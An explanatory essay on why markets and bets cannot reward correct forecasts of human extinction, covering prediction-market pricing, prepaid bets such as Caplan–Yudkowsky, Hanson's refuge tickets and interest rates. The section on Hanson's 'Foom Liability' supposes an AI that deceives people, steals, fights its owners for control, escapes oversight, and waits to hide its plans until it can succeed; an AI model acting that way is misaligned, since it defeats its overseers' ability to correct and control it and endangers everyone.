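# Apocalypse bets: why markets cannot reward correct forecasts of extinction

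## Why a correct forecast of extinction earns nothing

An apocalypse bet is a wager on whether humanity will still exist at a stated date. Bets help reveal what people believe, because someone who must pay for being wrong has a reason to think before naming a number. This fails for extinction, because anyone who bets on it and wins cannot collect. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the blog post *Refuge Markets* that speculative markets have "an obvious problem forecasting the end of the world". Hanson and others have looked for ways around the problem: bets that pay the pessimist in advance, tradable tickets to disaster shelters, inference from interest rates, and scoring rules that reward forecasters before anyone knows the outcome.

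### From belief to price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi are two large ones that use real money. Suppose a contract pays one dollar some years from now if a certain party wins an election, and a trader thinks the chance of that is 20%. Because the trader has to wait for the money, a dollar from the contract is worth less than a dollar today. If a safe bond that pays a dollar on the settlement date costs 90 cents now, the contract is worth 0.20 × 90 = 18 cents to the trader. The opposite contract, which pays if the party loses, is worth 72 cents. Together they are worth 90 cents, the same as the bond, because a person who holds both is sure to get a dollar. Dividing the contract's 18 cents by the bond's 90 gives the trader's 20%.

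Page and Clemen (2013) examined a large set of prediction market transactions and found that prices were reasonably well calibrated for events that were near but significantly biased for events further off.

Traders also disagree, and the price combines their views. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets. The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Ignoring the waiting time, if two equally rich traders put the probability at 50% and 10%, the price is 30 cents.

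### The same contract on extinction

An extinction contract pays one dollar only if humanity has died out by the settlement date. If humanity survives, the contract expires worthless, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left to collect the dollar. The contract is therefore worth nothing to any buyer, whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or 99%. Anyone who can sell it at a positive price keeps the money in every outcome they survive. The forum post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that Polymarket and Kalshi list no market on human extinction in large part because everyone could buy "No" and count on a profit.

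The obvious reply is to read the probability off the other side. A survival contract pays one dollar if humanity is still here, and its value does depend on p: it is (1−p) × 90 cents, or 72 cents at p = 20%. In the election example, dividing by the price of a bond turned such a number back into a probability. But a plain bond is also useless to its owner in a world without people, so the bond too is worth (1−p) × 90 cents. (The 90 cents now stands for a dollar that is sure to reach a living owner.)

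| p | Extinction contract | Survival contract | Plain bond | Survival contract ÷ bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 89.1 cents | 89.1 cents | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 72 cents | 72 cents | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 36 cents | 36 cents | 1 |

Someone who applied the usual recipe to these prices would conclude, in every row, that survival was certain.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general form of this result in the July 2026 version of their paper. Finance theory prices an asset by multiplying what it pays in each possible future by a weight M, the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors today value one more unit of consumption in that future. The price is the expected value of the product. Andrews and Farboodi presume that human investors attach no value to payouts after human extinction, so M is zero there. For two assets A and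 B that pay on the same date, the ratio of prices V is then

$$\frac{V(A)}{V(B)}=\frac{E[M A \mid M>0]}{E[M B \mid M>0]}$$

The relative price of the two assets depends only on what investors believe about worlds in which a payment still has value. Both prices include the factor (1−p), which cancels when one is divided by the other. The survival contract and the bond both pay a dollar in all of those worlds, so the ratio of their prices is 1. The extinction contract pays nothing in any of them, so the ratio of its price to the bond's is 0.

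The cancellation also distorts the prices of contracts on other subjects. The forum post on anthropic bias derives the break-even price of a contract on any event as the probability of that event given that extinction does not happen first. It gives the example of a bet that a die will show 4, 5 or 6, where a roll of 1 cancels all bets. The true chance is a half, but the fair price is 60 cents because three of the five rolls that count are winners. By the same formula, a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 10% overall, but at only 5% if a given event occurs, should pay about 5.6% more than usual for a contract on that event. However, according to the post, the effect is too small to be worth trading on in markets that close within a year.

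Extinction risk can still affect the level of prices. In the table, the bond's price falls from 89.1 cents to 36 cents as p rises, so a society that expected to die out should pay less for promises of future money. But a price of 72 cents is equally consistent with a 20% risk of extinction and ordinary discounting, or with no risk and investors who care less about the future for other reasons. Attempts to read extinction risk from interest rates have to separate these two explanations.

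### Selling before the end

In a market with a known last date, the chance to resell an extinction contract should not give it a price above 0. A pessimist might plan to buy contracts at 2 cents, wait for alarming news, and sell them at 5 cents to somebody more frightened. This plan fits a definition of speculation that Tirole (1982) adopts in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*: investors speculate if the right to resell makes them pay more than they would if they had to hold the asset forever. In Tirole's model of such a market, the price equals the value of what the asset itself will pay. Whoever buys an extinction contract on the last day has nobody to sell to, and so offers 0. A buyer on the day before foresees this and also offers 0, and so on back to the present. Tirole allows that traders with different prior beliefs may have reason to speculate, but disagreement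 about p doesn't help here, because pessimists and optimists agree that the final payment is worth nothing.

Real people do not reliably reason this way. In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2012) offered experimental subjects an asset that everyone knew to be worthless. Three traders acted in sequence without being told their positions, and each could buy at ten times the previous price. A trader who bought and resold turned one unit of capital into ten, while one who could not resell lost it. At most prices the chance of being last was 4/7, so if the next trader was sure to buy, a purchase returned 3/7 × 10, or about 4.3 units on average. Buying could be rational when the price had no ceiling, because no trader could be certain of being last. With a ceiling, the backward argument applied and rational traders should have refused. Subjects bought in both versions, and when there was a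 ceiling, they bought more readily the further the price was below it. An extinction contract has a ceiling, since nobody has reason to pay more than a dollar for it, but this evidence suggests it might still find buyers.

Their price would not measure p, however, because the subjects were guessing about the next buyer of an asset whose value was zero throughout. Something similar happened on Polymarket in 2025, when "Yes" on the return of Jesus Christ that year traded at around 3 cents. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the total wagered at 3.3 million dollars. The forum post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* explains how people might buy "Yes" without believing in the return. People who bet "No" have locked up 97 cents per contract until December. If a more exciting market opens in the meantime, some of them will sell at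 a loss to free their cash, and holders of "Yes" can then sell at perhaps 6 cents. As a precedent, the post cites contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, which rose from about 0.3 to 1.5 cents in the last days before the 2024 election, although the post put the chance of such a win at 0.1%. It adds that a contract called "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025" would be purely a bet on how badly traders will want money later. An extinction contract is equivalent, since nobody would be alive to collect on "Yes".

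A bet on a later price can move that price. In February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026), a second market opened on whether the price of that year's contract on Christ's return would pass 5%. People who bet that it would then had a reason to buy "Yes" on the original contract, and they pushed its price to 4.7%.

In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox proposes a more careful version of the resale idea, which is to bet on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and, he assumes, know better. Fox calls this an "indirect and imperfect method". Suppose a contract pays out in 2030 whatever an extinction contract for 2040 costs on that day. Rational traders in 2030 will price the extinction contract at 0, because extinction would leave no one to collect the payment, so the earlier contract is worth 0 as well. If the traders are not rational, its value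 depends on their mood.

One can replace the later price with a later poll. The creator of *If humanity survives to 2100*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, promises to poll experts in 2100 on how likely an AI catastrophe should have seemed to people in 2023. This gives the contract a final payment on which traders can base its price, but the payment depends on expert opinion, and the poll can happen only if humanity survives. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes another design, which ends trading at a random time and pays out the closing price. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such self-resolving markets are truthful only if traders start from a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had seen the same evidence.

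Manifold also lists direct questions on extinction, where the theory predicts a price of zero. James Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 is listed at 14%, with 814 traders. Anyone who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect even play money, so the 14% is hard to explain as the result of traders seeking profit. The pseudonymous forum post *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that such markets "trade more like opinion polls". That seems right, and opinion polls can be useful, but they lack the discipline of the profit motive, which was the reason for having a market.

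### Disasters that leave someone to pay

Many catastrophes fall short of extinction, and some that end in extinction would take years. A nuclear war followed by a long winter, for example, would leave time to settle a contract on the war. How closely the price then tracks the probability depends on how much traders value the winnings. Let s be the value to a trader of a dollar after the disaster, relative to a dollar without the disaster, counting the chance of being alive to receive it. "Yes" is worth p × s × 90 cents and "No" is worth (1−p) × 90 cents, so the share of "Yes" in the total, which people read as the probability, is ps/(ps + 1 − p). If p is 20%, this share is 20% when s is 1, 11% when s is a half, and 2.4% when s is a tenth. In the case of extinction, s is zero. Settling the contract a few days before extinction would make little difference, because the winners would have no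 time to spend the money.

Market prices can also overstate the risk. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish extinction from disasters in which an asset keeps paying while people are poor. An extra dollar is worth more to people then, so s may exceed 1. At s = 2, the same 20% risk would appear in prices as 33%. The currency of the payout matters too. A commenter on the anthropic bias post, writing from Australia, expects the Australian government to outlast most others in a nuclear war, and hesitates to bet on one because the winnings would be in US dollars.

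Some contracts settle before any harm is done. The anthropic bias post describes a hypothetical market on whether a president will press a button that launches every missile three weeks later. Traders will still be alive to pay and collect when it settles, so the price can reflect how likely they think the president is to press the button. It does not measure how likely pressing the button is to cause extinction.

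Even when a market settles, its forecast may be poor. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that simple statistical baselines forecast flu and measles better than Polymarket's contracts did. In the first flu market it examined, traders had left 7.84% of the probability on outcomes that surveillance data had already ruled out. The evidence covers one platform and a single season, but these markets had prompt, public and undisputed results, which traders cannot expect from any market on a global catastrophe.

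### Why experience does not correct the optimists

Even if traders ignored everything above and bet on extinction as they would on an election, the market would still have no way to learn. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that when an event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability that trader gave it, divided by the price. When it does not happen, the multiplier is the probability the trader gave to it not happening, divided by the price of "No". The two equally rich traders from the earlier example put the probability at 50% and 10%, and the price is 30 cents. If they are betting on an ordinary event and it happens, the first trader ends up with 83% of the money, and the price of the next such contract rises to 43 cents. If it does not happen, that trader is left with 36%, and the next price is 24 cents. Over many events the money moves to whoever has been more accurate,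 and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that it moves exactly as Bayes' law, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, would require.

Now suppose the event is extinction within the year, and a new contract opens every January. The price can fall to 24 cents, but nobody would be alive to see it rise to 43. After five years of survival, the pessimist holds 5% of the money and the price is 12 cents. If the pessimist had been right about the yearly risk, humanity would have had a one in 32 chance of surviving that long, and even then the price would have moved toward the optimist's forecast.

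This movement is partly justified, since five years of survival are real evidence against a yearly risk of 50%, though how strong that evidence is remains disputed. Nick Bostrom and his co-authors argued in a 2010 paper that people may underestimate some such risks because only survivors can examine the record. The problem is greater with smaller risks, because survival is likely on either estimate and a single settlement gives little evidence about which is right. If one trader puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, the second comes out ahead whenever anyone survives to settle the bet, even if the first was right. Reputation works the same way. A forecaster who overstates the danger loses a little each year and eventually runs out of money or loses their audience, while one who understates it earns a small, steady profit and keeps a clean record until extinction.

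A market in near misses would restore some of the feedback. Asteroids that pass between the Earth and the Moon, accidents in laboratories handling dangerous germs, and conventional wars between nuclear powers all leave survivors, and they recur often enough that traders would lose money by overestimating or underestimating their frequency. Such a market could produce a well-tested estimate of how often near misses occur. To turn that estimate into a probability of extinction, someone must still estimate how many near misses occur for each disaster that kills everyone, and no trader can ever make money by getting that number right.

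## The 2017 Caplan–Yudkowsky bet and other bets paid in advance

Nobody can collect a payment after extinction, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that AI may kill everyone, proposed a version of this in his 2007 post "The Apocalypse Bet". Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects this in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the first then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. Whoever named the right date comes out ahead. Yudkowsky imagined a market in such contracts, whose prices would indicate when people expected the end. The prices would not distinguish a catastrophe from a happy future in which nobody needs gold, but one could ask the participants why they had bet.

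Robin Hanson objected in the comments that bets like this would only reveal interest rates, in which impatience is very hard to separate from doubts about whether anyone will have to repay. In the example, the borrower repays two ounces of gold for each ounce ten years later, an interest rate of 7.2% a year. One borrower might accept that rate out of impatience alone. Another might discount the future by only 2% a year but see a 5% chance each year that something will cancel the debt. The borrower's own death could also cancel it. One commenter described an old man with no concern for his heirs who takes the gold, spends it, and dies before repaying.

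Yudkowsky proposed to deal with such cases by making the bet binding on both parties' estates. He replied to Hanson that a market of people thinking about the end of the world might still settle on a different interest rate from the bond market's. Hanson answered that it would be hard to ensure that traders thought about any particular topic, because they would consider whatever seemed most relevant to the price. Yudkowsky later conceded that Hanson was right and the scheme did not work.

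### The terms of the 2017 bet

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist who had won every public bet he had made. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, but he could hardly collect in that case. He remarked that, for the same reason, he would have given the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

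The bet includes a clause on heirs, so Yudkowsky's death would not necessarily cancel the debt. If he dies, his main heir must pay it, provided that heir inherited more than $200 from him. If Caplan dies, the debt is payable to his heirs.

The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets. In the comments on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about 2030, but added that when he jokingly asked himself what to wish for, survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask.

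### What the terms imply about p

Money that doubles in 13 years grows by 5.5% a year. Caplan noted that investing at a real interest rate of 5.5% would give him the same result without betting, and he described the bet as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level.

For the pessimist, the answer depends on p and on impatience. Let d be the rate at which the pessimist discounts future money for reasons other than extinction. The $100 is certain, and the $200 falls due with probability 1−p, so the pessimist gains if

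$$100 > \frac{(1-p)\times 200}{(1+d)^{13}}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > 1-\frac{(1+d)^{13}}{2}$$

With no discounting, the pessimist gains from the bet only if p exceeds 50%. The threshold is about 35% at a discount rate of 2%, and 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, the pessimist gains at any p above zero.

This calculation applies to someone who cannot borrow. A person who can borrow $100 at a real rate of 3% would owe $147 in 2030, which is $53 less than Yudkowsky would owe Caplan. Extinction would cancel either debt, so any loan at a rate below 5.5% is better than the bet, whatever p is. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* reaches the same conclusion by drawing the cash flows, which show that a prepaid bet is a loan with all the interest due at the end. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the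 bet was really just a loan, apart from the element of public debate.

Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative, because p cancels when he compares the bet with a bond, as it did for the survival contract. Someone who privately thought extinction 60% likely, but still meant to save the $100, would have the same reason to prefer the bet to a bond paying 2%.

A commenter on Caplan's post reports making a much smaller bet with Yudkowsky in 2008, paying him $10 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. At 5.5% a year, $10 takes 86 years to grow to $1,000, so impatience explains little of these odds. Ignoring discounting, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. That figure is not p, since a person could think the combination unlikely either because they expected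 such an AI to kill everyone or because they did not expect anyone to build it. Yudkowsky may also not have thought very hard about a bet that paid him only $10.

### Larger sums and shorter terms

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical of spending on extinction risk, looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against. He chose Greg Colbourn, who thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. As he explained in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, in January 2028.

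Colbourn then became the second person to bet with Caplan, as Caplan reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. He said the other terms were the same as in 2017.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if the world survives, before inflation | Term | Implied real rate per year | Pessimist gains if p exceeds (at a 2% discount rate) |
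|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 20.8% | 46% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | at least 19% | 46% |

The similar thresholds in the last column cover very different periods. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the 2017 terms are worth taking for a pessimist who puts it at 3.3% a year or more, while the 2026 terms require at least 14% a year. Caplan argued that pessimists should find his defeat even more foreseeable now, because AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. But to prefer the new terms for that reason, they would need to think the yearly risk had more than quadrupled.

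Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%, slightly above the threshold. But his taking the bet does not reveal his p, because he gave two other reasons for it, and either could be enough on its own. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the period if the world survived. Someone who can earn more than 20.8% a year after inflation should borrow at 20.8% even if p is zero. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028, because it might help to prevent the catastrophe. This reason would also justify the bet at p = 0, so long as the campaign has some other use for early money.

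Grilo also wanted the money so that he could donate more to animal welfare, and he believed such donations would do almost as much good in 2028 as in 2024. The two men could therefore both have gained even if they had agreed about extinction, because one wanted money for his cause sooner than the other did.

A third agreement had different terms and covered much more than extinction. In March 2025 a forum user described it in bruce (2025), *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. The user gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, on condition that more than a billion people were alive on each date. The implied interest rate is roughly 20% a year. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would cancel Colbourn's debt while leaving hundreds of millions of survivors.

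### Default and collateral

For the optimist, the main danger is that the pessimist survives and does not pay. Pessimists have good reason to spend the money early, and the more convinced they are of the danger, the less reason they have to save for the settlement date. In 2017, Caplan could accept a 35% chance of default and still do as well on average as with a safe bond paying 2% a year. Grilo compared his bet with investing in global shares at 5% a year. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by the settlement date, so to match it he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 due. He expected about 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and on information Colbourn had shared.

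Default risk also makes the bet harder to interpret. Someone who never intends to repay will profit whatever probability they assign to extinction, so accepting the money is evidence of a belief only if the person is likely to honour the debt.

The usual remedy is collateral. Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called the prepaid bet an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist receives the premium at once and pays out only if the world survives. For $1 received today, Jones suggested repaying $2 after 12 years with collateral and perhaps $4 without, equivalent to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. Leaving impatience aside, an honest pessimist without collateral gains only if they put the probability of extinction above 75%, compared with 50% for one with collateral. The obstacle is therefore the pessimist's "own trustworthiness", as Jones put it, and distrust can affect the terms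 of the bet more than the belief it was supposed to measure.

Cash collateral defeats the purpose of paying the pessimist in advance, because a pessimist who receives $100 and locks up $200 until 2030 has $100 less to spend before the end than if they had never bet. A commenter on Grilo's post told Colbourn that he would do better to donate the smaller sum himself. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he thought there was a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. This answers part of the objection, because locking up money matters little if its owner wasn't going to spend it. But the owner could also have skipped the bet and spent some of their other savings.

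A house is better collateral, since its owner can live in it until the world ends and still spend the money borrowed against it. *Loans are bets on doom* therefore suggests a mortgage that defers as much of the repayment as possible, though few banks still offer one. Private bettors find it harder to use a house as collateral. Colbourn had one to offer, but he had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract. Grilo ended up relying on trust, and the 2025 agreement used a deed of gift in the hope of making the promise easier to enforce.

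Colbourn's early offers show the difficulty. Before the bet with Grilo, he had offered for nearly a year on X to take up to $250,000 and repay double in five years, a return of about 15% a year. Only one person had accepted, for around $30. Some people had probably not seen the offer, but a secure investment with that return would have attracted more money even with little publicity.

### Reputation as the real stake

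A pessimist who bets when a loan would be cheaper must want something else from the bet. Several commenters raised this with Colbourn. One suggested that he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI, and repay about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral if the market fell. Even at 15% for the whole period, a €10,000 loan would cost about €16,700 to repay, which is less than he promised Grilo even before adjusting for inflation. He agreed that he had bet mainly to signal how seriously he took the danger. He would count it as a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

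A bet can attract publicity that a loan would not. But the more a person gains from publicity, the less we can infer about their beliefs from the terms they accept. One critic called it "slightly bad" to present a bet as a test of belief when the aim is to promote a cause, and another thought the practice makes every bet a weaker signal. Colbourn denied that he was betting at a loss, saying he had a 50% chance of never repaying. The comparison with the loan suggests he at least overpaid, though the loan carried risks that the bet did not.

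The bet also exposes Yudkowsky to a reputational risk that Caplan doesn't share. If people are still alive in 2030, newspapers can report that a famous pessimist lost his bet, and that may hurt Yudkowsky more than losing $100. Such reports would be somewhat unfair, because he said at the time that the bet was partly a joke.

### Why pessimists do not borrow heavily

Caplan ended his 2026 post by accusing AI pessimists of insincerity. He said he had never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and he thought they obviously would be if they took their own view seriously.

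Some pessimists do borrow a little. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expects drastic change soon, has written that this expectation is why his family had not paid off their student loans and why he bought a car on credit with the longest term he could get. But few lenders will give a large unsecured loan with nothing due for ten years, and a person who spends the money loses the means to repay it. Kokotajlo has also argued that money was not what limited his research, so only a very large sum would have helped him do much more good. This is a fair answer for someone trying to prevent the catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why a pessimist who has given up hope would not want money for personal spending, such as a better holiday.

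A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* gives a more general reply, which card players call playing to your outs. The commenter argues that if there is a 95% chance that the universe will vanish overnight, one should plan for the other 5%, in which retirement savings will still be useful. This example overstates the case because one night leaves no time to spend anything. With several years left, a pessimist has to weigh spending now against poverty later.

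In a standard model of spending, each doubling of a person's yearly spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing. Suppose someone has $5 million to spend over 50 years and can move it between years without paying interest. If the only risk of extinction comes at the end of year five, with probability p, the best plan is to spend 1/(1−p) times as much per year before that date as after it.

| p | Yearly spending in the first five years | Yearly spending afterwards |
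|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $122,000 | $98,000 |
| 50% | $182,000 | $91,000 |
| 99% | $917,000 | $9,200 |

At p = 50%, the change of plan is worth only as much as spending 3% more every year, and interest would reduce the gain. A sincere pessimist with that estimate might reasonably not bother. Caplan's charge is strong against people who say that extinction within a few years is almost certain, but much weaker against those who put the probability at 20%.

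Even people who are certain to die soon may not do what is optimal in the model. *You can't really bet on doom* reports that, in research on spending before death, a fatal diagnosis has surprisingly little effect on non-medical spending. The post also points out that campaigners who emptied their pensions for a farewell tour would look less credible to the officials they hope to persuade. If so, a pessimist's ordinary finances are weak evidence about their p.

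The settlement date also matters. A pessimist who expects extinction in 2032 should refuse any bet that settles in 2030, because they would have to repay Caplan double and would then have only two years to earn the money back.

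## Robin Hanson's shelter tickets and the evidence from bond yields

Another approach is to look for extinction risk in the price of something that people want for its own sake and that keeps its value until shortly before the end. Hanson proposed creating tickets to a disaster shelter as such a good. Other economists have looked at government bonds, which investors already trade in large quantities.

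### A shelter and a resort

Hanson first described refuge tickets in July 2008, in *Refuge Markets*, after a talk at a conference on global catastrophes. He wanted speculators to trade an asset that "remains valuable as close as possible to the end". His example was a place in a mine with years of food and power. At all times, 40 expert hunter-gatherers, 10 technicians and 30 amateurs would live there. The mine would open every six months for supplies and new residents, and a ticket would entitle its holder to one of the amateur places for a stated period.

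In December 2010 he revised the design in *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The shelters would now be underground, some near major transport links. He estimated that a shelter with air, water, food and power for 36 people for four years would cost $2 million, or just under $14,000 per person per year. Experts on site would decide when a disaster justified sealing the doors, and whoever was inside would stay until the experts opened them again.

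The price of a refuge ticket should rise with the danger, but it also depends on interest rates and on how rich people are. To remove these influences, Hanson would pair each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but gives little protection, such as a cheap hotel with the refuge dug beneath it. A subsidised dealer would exchange tickets to one for tickets to the other. Hanson would gauge the danger by how many resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket.

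Suppose, using invented numbers, that traders value a week at the resort and a quiet week in the shelter at $100 each. They see a one in 10,000 chance that the experts will seal the shelter that week, and would value being inside at $1 million if that happened. The chance of protection adds $100 to the value of a shelter ticket, so it sells for $200, the price of two resort tickets.

| Situation | Resort ticket | Refuge ticket | Ratio |
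|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $200 | 2 |
| Higher interest rates halve the value of everything in the future | $50 | $100 | 2 |
| People grow richer and will pay twice as much for both comfort and safety | $200 | $400 | 2 |
| The chance of a disaster that seals the shelter doubles | $100 | $300 | 3 |
| Traders expect the staff to honour only half the tickets in a disaster | $100 | $150 | 1.5 |
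| Traders see a 20% chance that everyone, in or out of the shelter, dies before the date | $80 | $160 | 2 |

The ratio equals 1 + qB/h, where q is the chance that the experts seal the shelter, B is the value of being inside when they do, and h is the value of a week at the resort. An observer who sees a ratio of 2 knows that qB/h is 1, but needs B/h to work out q. In this example B/h is 10,000, so traders put q at 1 in 10,000. An observer who guessed that B/h was 100,000 would get 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The correction for wealth is also rough, as Hanson acknowledged. If people get richer and will pay three times as much for safety but only twice as much for a hotel room, the ratio rises even though the danger has not changed.

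### Tickets that depend on a policy

Hanson thought the tickets would be most useful for comparing policies. A conditional ticket is valid only if a stated event has happened by a stated date. His example in 2008 was a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia, and in 2010 it was a government programme to engineer the climate. Traders would exchange conditional refuge tickets for conditional resort tickets, setting one ratio for the case where the programme goes ahead and another for the case where it does not.

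Suppose the ratio is 1.5 with the programme and 2 without it. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 0.5 and 1, so traders think the risk is half as large with the programme as without it. Nobody needs to know B/h to make this comparison, as long as B/h is the same in both cases.

However, it does not prove that the programme reduces the risk. If governments would start the programme only once the climate was already deteriorating, the ratio could be higher with the programme even though it reduced the risk. Traders would be estimating how dangerous the world will be if the programme goes ahead, not how much danger the programme removes.

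Hanson expected refuge tickets to escape anti-gambling laws because they are claims on a physical service. He noted that people already seemed free to trade sports tickets that depend on which teams play. But he conceded that ticket sales would not cover the cost of the shelters, so somebody would have to subsidise them to gain the information and improve humanity's chance of survival.

### What the ticket price would miss

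Commenters on Overcoming Bias doubted that shelter staff would honour the tickets. One imagined a holder trying to claim a place "ahead of some pregnant woman", and another expected the guards to let in their own families. Hanson replied that the prices would be useful as long as there was a substantial chance that staff would honour the tickets. He pointed to a company that had sold a thousand shelter places, and guessed that at least a quarter of them were for people other than the buyers and their close friends and family.

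He also argued that doubts about the staff would distort a comparison of policies only if the policy changed how likely the staff were to honour tickets, and asked what policy could plausibly do that. One candidate is a policy that makes disasters rarer but more severe, because guards are most likely to break the rules when they are most frightened. The ratio would then fall more than the risk, making the policy look safer than it was.

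Because some ticket holders might not arrive in time, Hanson suggested selling several tickets to each place, ranked by priority. If a first-priority holder failed to appear, the staff would choose at random among the second-priority holders who had come, and so on down the list. The total price of the tickets to one place should then depend less on whether any particular person can get there. He had no solution for changes in the local supply of shelter places, or for combining prices from many pairs of shelters and resorts.

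None of these replies helps with a disaster that the shelter cannot withstand. In the last row of the table, a 20% chance that everyone dies lowers both prices by a fifth and leaves the ratio at 2, for the same reason that extinction risk cancelled when we compared a survival contract with a bond. Hanson himself limits the signal to disasters "where refuge residence substantially raises your chance of survival". He suggested building shelters of several strengths, so that the differences in price would show how severe a disaster traders expected. But the risk of a disaster too severe for even the strongest shelter would not affect those differences.

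Fear of a pandemic that someone designed with AI's help could raise the ratio, because a sealed shelter protects against germs. But a hostile AI far more capable than people could break into the shelter or wait outside until the food ran out, so traders who feared only this would not raise the ratio.

### Charging AI owners for near misses

Hanson later suggested a way to make AI companies pay for extinction risk in advance, through the courts. In *Foom Liability*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he considered an AI that improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. "Foom" is slang for this kind of sudden growth. Nobody can sue after extinction, so he would impose extra damages for lesser harms that resemble it. Owners would be liable however careful they had been, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers are, and would have to carry insurance in case they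 could not pay. The damages would be

$$D=(M+H)\times F^{N}$$

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above 1. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, stole from others, or was negligently monitored by its owner.

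Suppose an AI agent deceives people to steal $1 million from a stranger. Three conditions apply, so N is 3. If M is $1 million and F is 2, the owner pays ($1 million + $1 million) × 2³ = $16 million. If the AI had also improved itself, changed its values and fought its owners, N would be 6 and the owner would pay $128 million.

Insurers would have to forecast such incidents, but their premiums would also depend on M and F. Like prices in a market for near misses, the premiums would not show how often a near miss leads to extinction.

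The proposal also assumes that near misses are common. Hanson argued that the extinction scenario requires so many specific things to happen that partial versions, such as an AI trying and failing to hide its plans, should occur much more often. But an AI that understands its situation has reason to wait until it expects to succeed, and if it waits, the first serious incident might cause extinction.

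The size of the penalty depends on how many near misses occur for each extinction. Even at $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $8,000 trillion. If there were a million near misses for each extinction, a penalty of $8 billion for each near miss would make owners bear that cost in advance. If there were only a hundred, each penalty would have to be $80 trillion, which no owner or insurer could pay. Smaller penalties would still encourage some care, and Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if it applied worldwide.

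### Extinction risk in interest rates

Bonds need no new institution. A standard model of saving gives the real interest rate as

$$r=\rho+\sigma g$$

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not be alive to enjoy it. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher interest rate.

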